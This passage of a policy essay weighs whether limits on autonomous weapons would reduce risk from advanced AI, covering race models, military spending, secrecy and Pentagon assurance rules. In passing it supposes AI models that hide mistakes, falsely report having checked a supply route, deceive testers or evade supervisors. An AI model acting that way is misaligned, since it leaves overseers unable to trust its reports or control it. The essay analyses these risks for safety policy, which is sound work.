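| 5 | 1 | 70% | 75% | 75% |

More hostility between teams makes the race more dangerous in every column of the table. Adding teams does too, although it can make the race safer when capability matters much more than cutting corners and each team knows only its own capability. The winner of a large field is then probably a very capable team, which can be careful and still win.

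The risk is lowest when teams know nothing about capabilities, because a team that doesn't know it is behind has less reason to gamble. *Racing to the Precipice* states in its abstract that the danger grows the more teams know about each other, but the table shows an exception. At hostility 0.5, two teams that know both capabilities run a slightly lower risk than two that know only their own.

All of this assumes that safety work slows development. There is some evidence that people behave as the model predicts when it does. In the experiment reported in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were losing chose unsafe development more often, and participants also reacted to their opponent's last move. But they were playing a game, and people running an AI company may behave differently. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic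 Risk* (2025) cites prominent safety researchers who resigned from leading laboratories, including OpenAI, in 2024 because they thought commercial deadlines were taking precedence over safety. These resignations support the claim that racing reduces safety work, but the researchers were complaining about commercial pressure.

A race may also do harm even if no one skips a test. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that a race would encourage secrecy and make it much harder for the United States and China to cooperate on safety research.

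### How later models change the picture

In *Racing to the Precipice*, the team with the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to a race between two states for a powerful military technology. A number called decisiveness sets how much a lead raises a state's chance of winning. With a lead of 0.2, a state wins 55% of the time if decisiveness is 1 and 98% if it is 20. When decisiveness is low, luck matters more and a state gains little by cutting corners, so both sides are more careful.

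Luck also affects whether a race is safer when rivals know each other's capabilities. Two states that learn this may compete less if they find they are far apart, but they may drop their precautions if they find they are nearly level. In the example that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, openness is more dangerous than secrecy when decisiveness is above about 6, and safer below that. Nobody knows the figure for advanced AI. Emery-Xu and colleagues also find that a race becomes more dangerous when the loser's tests can cause a disaster too, because each side then controls only part of the danger and its own caution does less to reduce it.

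Better safety technology can also raise the risk. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) attribute this to risk compensation, which means that people take more risks with something that has become safer. In an invented example, a government can deploy a powerful AI system with a 40% chance of disaster or a weaker one with a 5% chance. It chooses the weaker system because 40% is too high. Engineers then halve the danger of the powerful system, and the government decides that 20% is acceptable and deploys it. The risk it runs has risen from 5% to 20%. The engineers' work would lower that risk only if it brought the powerful system below 5%.

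Stafford and colleagues also find that the effect of falling behind depends on hostility. A state that is moderately hostile, or too far behind to have much chance, waits until it has caught up before using the risky technology. A very hostile state that is only a little behind uses it at once, and in that case the shared risk falls if the state catches up. A policy that slows one country may therefore make its rival more or less cautious.

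These models assume that competitors cannot agree to slow down. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when they might do so without a government forcing them. In their model, two companies can change speed at any time, while safety knowledge advances at a steady rate. If the more advanced company gets ahead of safety knowledge, a disaster that would permanently end both companies' profits becomes possible. The companies race when the risk is low, but racing is no longer an equilibrium when the risk is high, because each company would do better by holding back. At intermediate levels of risk, both racing and restraint are equilibria, so the outcome can depend on what each company expects the other to do.

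Fudenberg and Koh think that their results might also apply to the United States and China. If so, a weapons treaty would be most likely to help in the middle range, since it might persuade each government that the other can show restraint. Hidden progress makes restraint harder to maintain in their model, because a company can build a larger lead before its rival notices. This is nearly the opposite of the warning about information in *Racing to the Precipice*. The results probably differ because the teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model choose only once, whereas these companies can watch each other and respond.

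Other recent papers disagree about whether a very large danger would stop rivals from racing. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, they race however large the catastrophe is. A government might reason, for example, that if its rival will build the system anyway, holding back will not spare it the disaster. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that self-interest could instead lead two states to pause, depending on how much the winner would gain and how much damage an uncontrolled system would do. The models help identify which conditions matter but not which of them hold, and none of the models includes a weapons treaty.

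### Whether military rivalry drives the race

If companies would race just as hard without any military rivalry, then easing that rivalry will not slow them much. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) describes a race among three companies, with no armed forces involved. When they race, they take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Under a common rule on how much computing power goes into capability research, this would take 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 4%. The 18 months and the 75% are assumptions that Gan took from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

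Companies race partly out of ordinary impatience and partly because each bears only some of the danger that its speed creates. These two causes are too weak to explain such a fast race, and Gan attributes the rest to the contest for commercial leadership. Calling that contest commercial is partly a choice of label, because Gan set its strength so that the companies would choose to spend half of their computing power on research. A contest for military leadership could fill the same gap in the equations. The model shows that commercial motives could be sufficient, but not that they drive real companies.

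Spending is more direct evidence. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft expect to make capital investments of $720 billion to $740 billion in 2026 (Fitzgerald, 2026, *Follow the CAPEX*), nearly three times the level of two years ago (Chang, 2026, *AI spending surge puts tech giants' cash flow under scrutiny*). *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) puts the total for five companies at up to $828 billion.

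The Pentagon has also requested $75 billion for drones and defences against them in the 2027 budget, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026). Of this, $54.6 billion would go to an office for autonomous warfare, more than 240 times the $225.9 million it received the year before. However, a Pentagon official quoted by DefenseScoop (2026) described the largest part of the money as covering "autonomy, drone platforms and contested logistics". Much of it would therefore buy aircraft and supplies, not AI.

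Congress may not provide most of the money. Breaking Defense (2026) reported that the bulk of it depended on reconciliation, a budget procedure outside the normal yearly spending bills. Novelly (2026) reported in *'A terrible risk'* that by June, senators who write those bills doubted that another reconciliation package for defence would pass. The Senate Appropriations Committee's summary of its own bill, *Defense, 2027*, lists $6.2 billion for drones and defences against them.

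The Pentagon's full request is about a tenth of what the four companies are investing, and the Senate committee's figure is less than a hundredth. The comparison is rough because the companies' spending includes data centres for ordinary cloud services, while the military figures cover drones rather than all military AI and leave out China. But the error would have to be very large for armed forces to be the main source of money for advanced AI.

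Paul Scharre, a defence analyst, reached a similar view in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021). In an arms race, rival states expand their forces or military budgets unusually fast in response to each other, and Scharre found that spending on military AI was too small to qualify. AI is a general-purpose technology that comes largely from companies, so armed forces compete to adopt it well. Scharre still worried that fear of falling behind would lead them to field systems before testing them properly. His argument about spending still looks right for general-purpose models, but the Pentagon's 2027 budget request makes it less secure for drones.

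Military rivalry could affect the race through regulation as well as money, because fear of a foreign rival is a common reason not to regulate AI companies. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* notes that opponents of regulation, including the Trump administration, cite the risk of losing ground to competitors. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) describes the same objection to slowing down: a government that restrains its own industry may lose technological leadership to a foreign programme. In that case, the companies would set the pace of development, and military rivalry would help prevent anyone from slowing them down.

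The best argument that military rivalry drives the race is probably that it could discourage governments from making AI companies slow down. Several leaders of American AI companies said in September 2026 that they supported slowing development to give safety research time to catch up, according to Fudenberg and Koh. If they meant it, they need a rule that also binds their competitors. In Gan's model, one company's restraint achieves much less than a common rule, because the others slow down only part of the way. But a government that fears China may be unwilling to impose such a rule.

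Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) that talk of a race is dangerous even before anyone is racing. It encourages governments to see AI as something that one country wins and the others lose, which makes cooperation harder and may lead them to start racing. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) similarly argues that when a country actually races, its opponents become more likely to race too.

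Campaigners against autonomous weapons want to stop an arms race, but the easiest way to get attention is to announce that one has begun. In *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care*, Aguirre complains that rivalry between the United States and China is feeding an arms-race narrative about AI in general, which could extend to AGI. A campaign could add to that narrative unless it clearly distinguishes drones from general-purpose AI.

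### What a weapons limit would change

A limit on autonomous weapons would take away very little of the advanced chips, huge amounts of data and skilled researchers that developers of general-purpose models need. The software that recognises a tank has to run on a small chip inside a drone, whereas companies train general models in data centres. Battlefield video is useful for finding tanks but makes up little of what a chatbot learns from. Many AI researchers would not build autonomous weapons anyway. Aguirre reports that in a poll on the Asilomar Principles, a list of aims for AI development, the principle of avoiding an arms race in such weapons received the most support.

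A limit could even push some money towards general models. An army barred from buying autonomous drones might spend more on decision-support software, which most proposed weapons treaties would not cover. This effect would be small too, since spending the Pentagon's whole $75 billion request on data centres instead would add about a tenth to the four companies' investment.

So the limit would have to work through politics, by making rivals less hostile, which is why Armstrong and colleagues recommend building trust between nations. In the table above, two teams with a hostility of 1 that know only their own capability have a 50% chance of disaster. Lowering hostility to 0.9 would reduce that to 47%. But hostility in the model means how much a team would mind if its rival built advanced AI first. The American and Chinese governments could agree to limit small drones and still mind being second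 just as much, since advanced AI would also bring economic power, better intelligence and stronger cyberattacks.

A treaty limiting military AI might slow the race by making winning less valuable, but only if countries expected the winner to obey it. Coming second would be less frightening if the first country to build advanced AI could not use it to direct weapons. However, that country would have to obey the treaty just when it had become strong enough to ignore it. Its rival would know this in advance and have little reason to slow down.

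A treaty may also make rivals more suspicious. A fleet of drones that waits for human approval can become autonomous with a software update, so each side would have to trust that the other was complying, with little way to check. False beliefs about a rival have started an arms build-up before. In the late 1950s the Soviet Union exaggerated how many long-range missiles it had. The US Air Force privately believed that the Soviets were far ahead, and the United States hurried to catch up. Emery-Xu and colleagues write that when the United States discovered the mistake in 1961, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had four. The United States still went on to build more than 1,000 by 1965.

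No treaty limited those missiles, so biological weapons are a closer comparison. The United States renounced them in 1969, and the convention banning them took effect in 1975, without inspections. The Soviet Union joined the convention but secretly continued its programme. Although the United States had given up its biological weapons, Soviet biologists later said that fear of it catching up had encouraged them to put performance ahead of safety, according to Emery-Xu and colleagues. After the ban took effect, anthrax from a Soviet laboratory in Sverdlovsk killed dozens of people.

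The ban may not have made things worse overall, because without it the United States might have resumed its own work. But it did not ease the rivalry enough for the remaining programme to be run carefully. A weapons limit that each side suspects the other of breaking could have the same result, and the suspicion might spread to advanced AI, where a side would gain more by cheating.

### The indirect route through war

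Autonomous weapons might also affect AI safety by making war more likely. Aguirre expects governments to use force more readily when they risk fewer of their own soldiers and when victims cannot easily tell who attacked them. Commanders want to predict what their own weapons will do, but an enemy can exploit predictable behavior. Armed forces will therefore be under pressure to make their weapons faster and less predictable, which makes an accidental battle between them more likely.

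Bogosian, who also disputed Aguirre's estimates of what drone swarms could do, doubts much of this, arguing that governments go to war mainly over national interests and that history does not suggest more precise weapons have made them much more willing. An incident that destroys machines may be less likely to escalate than one that kills soldiers. Immediate retaliation is also less likely if nobody can tell who attacked. Aguirre replied that American drone strikes show that lower risks do lead to more violence, though not necessarily to war.

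Studies of earlier arms races don't settle whether they make war more likely. Emery-Xu and colleagues review research that found a correlation between rapid arming and war, as well as later work that found it only for some kinds of arms race. One of the later studies found no increase in conflict where the race involved nuclear weapons or bitter rivals, which gives some reason to worry less about the United States and China. All of these findings are correlations, and countries that expect a war tend to buy weapons whether or not the weapons make the war more likely.

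Even a small increase in the chance of war could outweigh the soldiers' lives that autonomous weapons might save. Aguirre assumes that a large nuclear war would kill one to seven billion people in the first year, and that it has a 0.5% to 20% chance of happening in the next few decades. If autonomous weapons raised that chance by a tenth, for example from 10% to 11%, they would cause between 500,000 and 150 million additional deaths on average. Aguirre thinks replacing soldiers with machines would save tens of thousands of lives at most.

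Bogosian replied that Aguirre's middle assumptions, four billion deaths and a 10% probability, give 40 million deaths, which is much closer to the lower end. Bogosian also argued that Aguirre had undercounted the lives automation could save. Wars involving states were killing about 87,000 people a year, so reducing this by a quarter would save about 650,000 lives over three decades. Bogosian accepted that a rise of a tenth in the probability of nuclear war would still outweigh this, but thought it too pessimistic to assume such a rise.

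The disagreement matters less than it seems to, because a small rise in the probability of nuclear war would cancel all 650,000 lives saved under either set of figures. If a nuclear war killed four billion people, a rise from 10% to about 10.02% would be enough. With Aguirre's lowest figures, the probability would have to rise by 13%, from 0.5% to about 0.57%. Bogosian later agreed that escalation to nuclear war mattered much more than some of the direct effects. Whether autonomous weapons raise the probability of nuclear war at all is still a guess.

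Nuclear weapons, not misaligned AI, would cause all of these deaths. The effect on misalignment risk depends on how much less careful a war would make AI developers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the risk of a misalignment catastrophe is 3% in peacetime and 4.5% if the great powers go to war. If autonomous weapons raise the chance of such a war from 10% to 11%, the overall risk rises from 3.15% to 3.165%. Even if the catastrophe killed all eight billion people, that increase would mean 1.2 million more deaths on average, compared with 40 million from the same rise in the chance of nuclear war.

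War might not make advanced AI more dangerous. A nuclear war could destroy chip factories and data centres and delay advanced AI for decades. A long conventional war seems more likely to make governments rush, because they would have both the motive and the money. The Manhattan Project, the American programme to build the first atomic bomb, cost 0.4% of the country's economic output by 1944. One of its physicists, Edward Teller, feared that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere and privately asked for a delay for more calculations and tests. His colleagues showed that this was unlikely, but some were still worried when they tested the bomb in July 1945.

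Emery-Xu and colleagues attribute part of this haste to American uncertainty about Germany's progress. Albert Einstein later said he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known Germany would fail to build one. But the United States went ahead with the test two months after Germany surrendered, when it was still fighting Japan and its enormous programme was close to success. If AI developers behave in the same way, a treaty that reduces military rivalry will do little for safety unless it comes well before they are close to building advanced AI.

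## Military secrecy and safety research

The physicists who feared that the first atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere could check one another's calculations, but secrecy kept them from asking anyone outside the Manhattan Project. Some AI researchers expect military interest to bring similar secrecy to their own field. Their argument has three premises: military programmes classify their work, classification keeps outside researchers from finding and fixing misalignment, and limits on military AI would keep more of the work open. If all three hold, a limit would lower D, because developers would learn of more flaws before they built a dangerous system. It would also lower F, because developers would have better ways to notice and stop such a system.

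The first premise is largely true. An enemy who knows when a drone misidentifies a tank can exploit the mistake, so armed forces have good reason to hide how well their systems work. However, some information is public. Simmons-Edler and colleagues list 26 military systems with AI or unmanned capabilities that developers or governments have publicly documented. Even so, governments and manufacturers are often vague about how autonomous a system is, which is one of the things a safety researcher would most want to know.

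### What classification blocks

The most obvious harm of military secrecy is that researchers cannot publish safety findings. Suppose a researcher discovers that a common training method makes models hide their mistakes. If the researcher publishes, other laboratories can check their own models within weeks. In a classified programme, only people with a clearance and a need to know will hear of the finding, and another team in the same ministry may use the same method.

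Classification also reduces the number of people who can test a system. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a model has a hidden flaw and each outside team has a 10% chance of finding it. The chance that at least one of ten teams finds it is 65%, but with only two equally skilled cleared teams it is 19%. Cleared teams may, however, get access to training data and internal records that outsiders never see. If that triples each team's chance to 30%, two teams reach 51% and three reach 66%, slightly more than the ten outside teams. A secret programme can therefore test well if it admits enough well-informed testers. This calculation assumes that the teams search independently, but testers with the same employer and training are likely to overlook the same things.

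Some failures appear only in use, so incident reports also matter. Suppose an army runs a commercial language model on a classified network, where the company that trained it cannot read the records. The model generates a false report that it has checked a supply route. The officers restart it and file a classified incident report. The company never learns of the failure and trains the next version, which millions of civilians will use, in the same way.

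Researchers who change jobs normally bring what they learned from failures to their new work, but those who leave a classified project must keep quiet about what went wrong there. Many foreign researchers cannot join such projects.

Military secrecy does less damage to safety research than it might because people in classified programmes can still read open research. Outside safety researchers miss only the findings that exist solely in those programmes, and there are probably few of these so far, since companies do most of the work on advanced AI. Companies also keep many of their own findings secret for commercial reasons, so some of what is hidden from outsiders today would stay hidden even if every army published everything.

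### How much of the warning is evidence

Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research*, argue that the danger to open research will grow with the military value of AI weapons. Such weapons were not central to any country's defence in 2024, but the researchers expected this to change, possibly within five to ten years. Machine learning and robotics would then become critical defence technologies, and governments with an advantage in them would try to keep it by controlling exports, publications and people.

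The United States had already imposed visa bans on some Chinese researchers, blacklisted several leading Chinese universities for contributing to AI weapons, and blocked exports of the most advanced AI chips to China. The paper only predicts the other restrictions (publication review, censorship and limits on travel), using words such as "may" and "likely". It supports the prediction mainly by comparison with nuclear scientists, whose travel and publications governments did restrict.

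In a 2025 paper, Simmons-Edler and colleagues call the risks of AI weapons "not theoretical", but their example of a university laboratory that starts to operate under military classification rules is hypothetical. As evidence, they cite a proposal by the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit to place military AI research centres in universities, and China's policy of combining academic and defence institutions. They also warn that adapting general-purpose models for military use encourages premature deployment, especially in classified settings, but they describe no case of this.

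Both papers are mainly about autonomous weapons and treat the threat to open research as one danger among several. Neither identifies a case in which secrecy kept a misalignment finding from people who needed it. They give good reasons to expect more secrecy but only indirect reasons to think secrecy will make advanced AI more dangerous.

Simmons-Edler and colleagues also argue that such restrictions are futile, which is convincing for drones. The V-Bat, a drone that can fly in autonomous swarms, needs a chip that performs 100 trillion operations a second, and the American export limit in 2023 was 48 times as high. Restrictions on people can even backfire. Early in the Cold War the United States expelled the rocket scientist Qian Xuesen, who then became the father of China's rocket programme. But even if export rules do nothing to stop drones, they might still slow the spread of general-purpose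 models, because advanced AI needs large numbers of the chips they cover.

Some of the pressure for secrecy comes from people who worry about AI. The 2024 paper criticizes several leading researchers for calling for restrictions on many machine learning topics, and says some had called for security clearances. It cites Yoshua Bengio's 2023 testimony to the US Senate about the threats from AI. Because this pressure has little to do with weapons, a limit on weapons would not remove it.

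### The case for secrecy

The strongest reason for secrecy is to protect a model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine how the model behaves. A thief who copies them can run the model without the developer's monitoring and can try to train away its safeguards. If the model is misaligned, someone has to keep each stolen copy under control, and that person will probably be less careful than the developer. But a laboratory can keep the weights secret and still publish what it learns about the model's faults.

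Some findings are dangerous to publish. A paper on how to train a model to deceive its testers would help people who want to detect such models, but also people who want to build them. Delaying publication can be useful if defenders use the time.

People with security clearances can still do safety work under secrecy. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the US National Security Agency (NSA), the Pentagon agency that breaks codes and intercepts communications, examines unreleased AI models more thoroughly than the public knew. The administration has rejected or pulled back several models. VandeHei, who approves of this, describes the NSA as the only federal agency with the skills and staff to test the most capable models. But its expertise is in code-breaking and computer security, so it may be much better at testing whether a model can break into a network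 than whether the model would deceive its operators.

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considered separately what happens when AI developers share source code, scientific results, data, safety techniques, capabilities and goals. Sharing safety techniques and goals looks beneficial, but sharing source code and science could be harmful, because rivals catch up and the race becomes closer just before someone builds advanced AI. A developer with a year's lead can spend six months making its system safer and still finish first, but not if its rivals can copy each discovery and are only a month behind. Bostrom therefore favoured partial openness, which would let outsiders contribute to a project's safety work and supervise its aims.

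By Bostrom's reasoning, military classification is a problem because it tends to hide a project's safety findings along with its capabilities. An army would lose much less by sharing the safety findings than by revealing the capabilities to a rival. Secrecy might protect a lead that the developer could use to be careful, but outsiders can't check whether the developer is using it that way.

### The rules that the White House did not publish

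In August 2026, the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing advanced AI models before release. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that the White House had not released the text. By then, the advocacy group Protect Democracy had sued for the documents. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) explains that the group wanted to know what the framework contains, which companies take part and what legal authority the government has for it.

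The two sides reached an agreement in September, but the administration then declined to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) gives details from the government's letter of October 30. The White House cyber office found 30 records totaling 60 pages and said it could not release any part of them. It withheld the seven-page framework under three exemptions in the freedom of information law, one of which covers classified information.

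The government is also publishing less about the results of its tests. In June, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) said that the administration had reportedly told the Commerce Department body that evaluates leading models to stop publishing reports on their capabilities. By November the body had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) adds that the White House had placed the body's officials in an informal reporting line, which raised concerns about their independence.

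Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the government tests for misalignment, what result would delay a release, or why it rejected particular models. If one of those models was rejected because it misled its testers, every other developer would benefit from knowing how it did so. This secrecy supports the second premise as far as outside checking goes, but it doesn't show that a dangerous flaw has escaped notice, and a secret review may well be safer than none.

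Officials could argue that developers would train their models to pass any test whose contents they knew. That is a good reason to hide the test questions, but a weaker one to hide the rules on who does the testing and what happens afterwards, although the seven pages may contain more than those rules.

The models in question are commercial products, and Protect Democracy sued two White House offices, the Commerce Department and the Treasury. The framework's secrecy does not come from a weapons programme, so it would continue even if governments banned all autonomous weapons.

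### The pause in cryptography research

A second dispute followed within weeks. VandeHei reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the government that their models were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. The administration asked them to pause. One fear among intelligence officials was that China would steal the work.

Accounts differ on whether all three companies paused their research. VandeHei found it unclear, but two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that all three had, according to Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). They said that Google's cryptography research had almost stopped in November, and one said that Anthropic's had been on hold since October. In a joint statement with OpenAI on December 5, Anthropic (2026) announced no pause. Both companies confirmed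 that they had found weaknesses in widely used cryptography, reported them to the government and restricted access to them, and said that they would not publish their methods. They also endorsed the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, nevertheless said on a podcast the next day that the government was right to decide who sees such work.

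The NSA is considering more lasting rules, according to the same Reuters report. People in the AI industry might need an American security clearance for sensitive cryptography work, and the agency might see any important finding first. Governments have rarely used clearances to restrict theoretical science. One of Reuters' sources said that some foreign cryptographers could lose access to their own work if the government classified it. The security expert Christopher Soghoian predicted that foreign companies would do the research instead: "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math." The pause had already set Anthropic back nearly two months, one source said, while some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones.

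In 2024, Simmons-Edler and colleagues predicted restrictions much like these clearances and government reviews of findings. But they expected autonomous weapons to cause them, and they deliberately left cyber warfare out of their paper. In this case, a military agency stepped in because civilian models had become good at mathematics.

Secrecy about flaws in encryption is fairly well justified. Organisations can switch to post-quantum standards, which rest on different mathematics, without knowing how the old systems fail, and an attacker would gain a great deal from the details. Anthropic and OpenAI have brought forward their own switch from several years away to the first half of 2027. For misalignment, nobody has a replacement ready, so researchers need the details of a failure to develop a remedy. An enemy also usually gains less from learning that a training method produces dishonest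 models. The same secrecy would therefore do more harm if officials applied it to misalignment by habit.

The pause may also affect safety more directly, because the companies test their models' cryptographic abilities partly to learn what the models can do before release. Developers need this information because a misaligned system that could break encryption would have a better chance of stealing passwords and getting around the people who supervise it. They will know less if the pause covers those tests, but they lose little if it covers only the search for new attacks.

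### Whether limits on military AI would keep research open

Most of the limits governments discuss would not require militaries to declassify anything. An army can require an officer to approve every attack and still keep its software, test results and failures secret. The commitment to keep people in charge of nuclear weapons does not oblige anyone to publish how AI performs in early-warning systems.

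A ban could increase secrecy if some states broke it. Governments have reasons to talk about lawful drone programmes, since they have to ask for money and their contractors want customers. A state that broke the ban would have to hide that its programme existed, as the Soviet Union did with its biological weapons programme. Its engineers could not invite outside testers or report an accident without exposing the violation.

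If every state complied with limits on military AI, most of the newly public research would be about systems that are of little use for studying misalignment. Engineers who had worked on secret targeting software might publish better ways to recognise a tank in fog, but such software has no hidden aims to study. Safety researchers would learn more from general-purpose models in classified use, but most proposed weapons treaties would not cover those models.

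How much a limit helps safety research depends on how many revealing failures happen in secret. Suppose, with invented numbers, that five in every hundred such failures of general-purpose models happen in classified programmes and that outsiders can study the other 95. A limit that brought one of the five into the open would give outsiders about 1% more to study. If 40 in every hundred happened in classified programmes and a limit opened the same fifth, outsiders could study 68 instead of 60, an increase of 13%. Both examples overstate how many failures outsiders can study today, because companies also keep failures to themselves. Still, access to military failures will probably become more valuable if armed forces come to rely on general-purpose models.

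### Restrictions that would require disclosure

A limit on military AI increases openness only if it requires someone to reveal something. Governments could, for example, keep general-purpose models off classified networks so that developers could see their failures. Armed forces that badly wanted the models would probably refuse, or build their own in even greater secrecy. It would be easier to let the developer's staff with security clearances read the records of a model's use and share the technical lessons with their company.

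Incident reports could spread such lessons further. A report on the model that claimed to have checked a supply route could leave out the unit, the place and the operation, but keep the model's version, the kind of instruction it received, what it did and how the staff noticed. Other developers could then test for the same behaviour. Armed forces would object that an enemy could exploit the failures described in these reports. This is true of a targeting system that fails in the desert, and sometimes of a language model if the report shows how to trigger the failure. In those cases, they could share the report only with the developer, or publish it once the failure is fixed.

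Simmons-Edler and colleagues recommend independent watchdogs inside command centres and detailed public reports on what autonomous weapons can do, where armed forces deploy them and with what results. They mainly want to expose war crimes and poor performance. The reports would provide more evidence about misalignment if they were also required to cover every case in which a system worked against its operators' instructions or gave them a false account of its actions.

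Their 2025 paper proposes international standards for validating AI weapons. Governments could agree on the standards without disclosing sensitive details, and each would run the tests with its own personnel. Outsiders would not see the results, but they could see what the tests cover and point out if, for instance, none of them checked for deception. The public knows less than this about the White House framework.

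Inspection could reveal more, but it could also make a race more dangerous. In the models by Armstrong and colleagues and by Emery-Xu and colleagues, rivals that learn each other's capabilities sometimes cut their precautions, especially when they discover they are nearly equal. Bostrom's distinction suggests that inspectors could avoid this by reporting on safety measures but not on capabilities. But inspectors cannot judge whether safeguards are adequate without knowing what the system can do. Each government would therefore have to show them its most capable systems and trust them not to tell its rivals how capable those systems are.

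## Military demand for reliable systems

Inspectors can judge safeguards only if somebody has worked out how to test them. One argument against broad limits on military AI is that armed forces may help pay for that work. Commanders need weapons that follow orders, so they will pay for assurance, meaning evidence from testing and analysis that a system will behave as required. Developers of advanced AI can then use the same methods. If this argument is right, military demand lowers both D and F, and a broad restriction would give up that benefit.

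Commanders have reason to want reliable weapons, since a weapon that picks the wrong target may kill their own soldiers. In a letter to Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, Senator Gallego (2026) warned about friendly fire and civilian deaths in allied countries, which might respond by closing their bases to American forces. An enemy could also trick a weapon into causing such an accident. Commanders therefore need systems that keep working while a skilled opponent tries to make them fail, which is more than most commercial customers ask for.

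In a June 2026 memorandum, the White House told national security agencies to adopt AI faster but also to ensure that it is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, according to CADE's *White House directs faster AI adoption across US national security agencies*. Safety researchers want much the same properties in advanced AI.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) contains its main rules on assurance for autonomous weapons. Suppose a company wants to sell the Pentagon a drone that finds and destroys radar vehicles without an operator choosing each one. The under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve the drone before formal development begins. They check that the design lets commanders exercise judgement over the use of force,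 and that the drone will stay within the area and time commanders intend. If the drone cannot stay within those limits, it must break off the attack or ask an operator before continuing.

Engineers then test the drone in realistic conditions, against an opponent who adapts and tries to defeat it. They have to look for unexpected behaviour and show that they can reprogram the drone quickly if it does something unintended. Senior officials review the drone again before it enters service. They check the test results, whether operators can understand the controls and switch functions off, and whether somebody will watch for changes that could cause failures. Any later change to the software requires more testing, and a big enough change requires a new review.

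Some weapons are exempt from the senior review, including those that attack only targets an operator has selected and supervised systems that defend bases or ships against incoming missiles. The deputy secretary can also waive the review when the military need is urgent. The exempt weapons must still undergo testing, and the waiver clause does not mention the testing rules.

Outsiders can't tell how often the review has stopped a weapon or changed its design. In September 2023, a Pentagon spokesperson declined to discuss the review of any particular weapon, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). The directive's revision earlier that year added a flowchart and a working group to guide officials through the review, but no major new limits on developing autonomous weapons, Breaking Defense reported.

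The directive would also miss much of what matters for advanced AI. It excludes cyber capabilities and anything that is not a weapon system, so it would probably not cover a language model that helps military staff plan a campaign. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes treating the whole kill chain, the sequence of steps from finding a target to attacking it, as a weapon system. That could bring general-purpose models under the testing rules.

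The directive defines a failure as any inability of the system to perform as its designers intended. That definition is broad enough to include misalignment, but the causes the directive lists are things like coding errors, jamming and decoys. Testers who worked through that list would have no particular reason to check whether a system behaves differently when it detects that it is being tested.

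The 2023 version was still in force in June 2026, when the White House ordered the Pentagon to update it within 90 days and review it every year. The deadline was September 3, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon met it. *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11* says the update should ensure that AI systems "respect the chain of command". But it also calls for removing unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment. Gallego feared that a hurried revision would cut testing short.

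### What defence research has produced

The directive also makes the under secretary for research and engineering responsible for developing new ways to test autonomous weapons. Much of the Pentagon's research on assurance has come from the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds risky, long-term projects. Three of its programmes give some idea of which parts of this research apply to advanced AI.

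The Explainable AI programme, which ran from 2017 to 2021, aimed to build systems that could explain their decisions well enough for people to know when to trust them, without becoming less accurate. Research teams developed explanations, such as highlighting the parts of an image that led a network to its answer, and measured whether they helped users. In *DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) Program: A Retrospective* (2021), David Gunning and colleagues reported that explanations were most helpful when the AI was wrong. They also found that the effort of interpreting an explanation could make users perform worse.

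Some of the programme's money went to research on language models. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), Kevin Meng, David Bau and colleagues looked for where a model stores a fact, such as the city the Eiffel Tower is in. They scrambled the model's input about the tower, then restored its internal signals one at a time to see which brought back the right answer. Editing the weights in that area made the model behave as if the tower were in Rome. In 2023, however, Peter Hase and colleagues found that the location this tracing identifies is a poor guide to where editing works best. DARPA and a charitable grant for alignment research each paid for part of the 2022 work, making it a clear case of military money supporting research that alignment researchers also wanted.

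DARPA's Assured Autonomy programme covered vehicles and aircraft with components that learn from data. Researchers tried to prove mathematically that a neural network would stay within set limits, and built monitors to watch it in use. In one test case, a network steered a taxiing aircraft along the centre of a runway, and a separate monitor could stop the aircraft if the network seemed unreliable.

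The monitors apply better to advanced AI than the proofs do. AI companies also use one system to monitor another, but language models are far too large for the proofs that work on small networks. In a standard test problem for these methods, a collision-avoidance system for drones, each network has only 300 artificial neurons in its hidden layers. A proof also needs a requirement written as a formula, and while engineers can write one for "stay within ten metres of the centre line", nobody knows how to write one for "do not deceive your operators".

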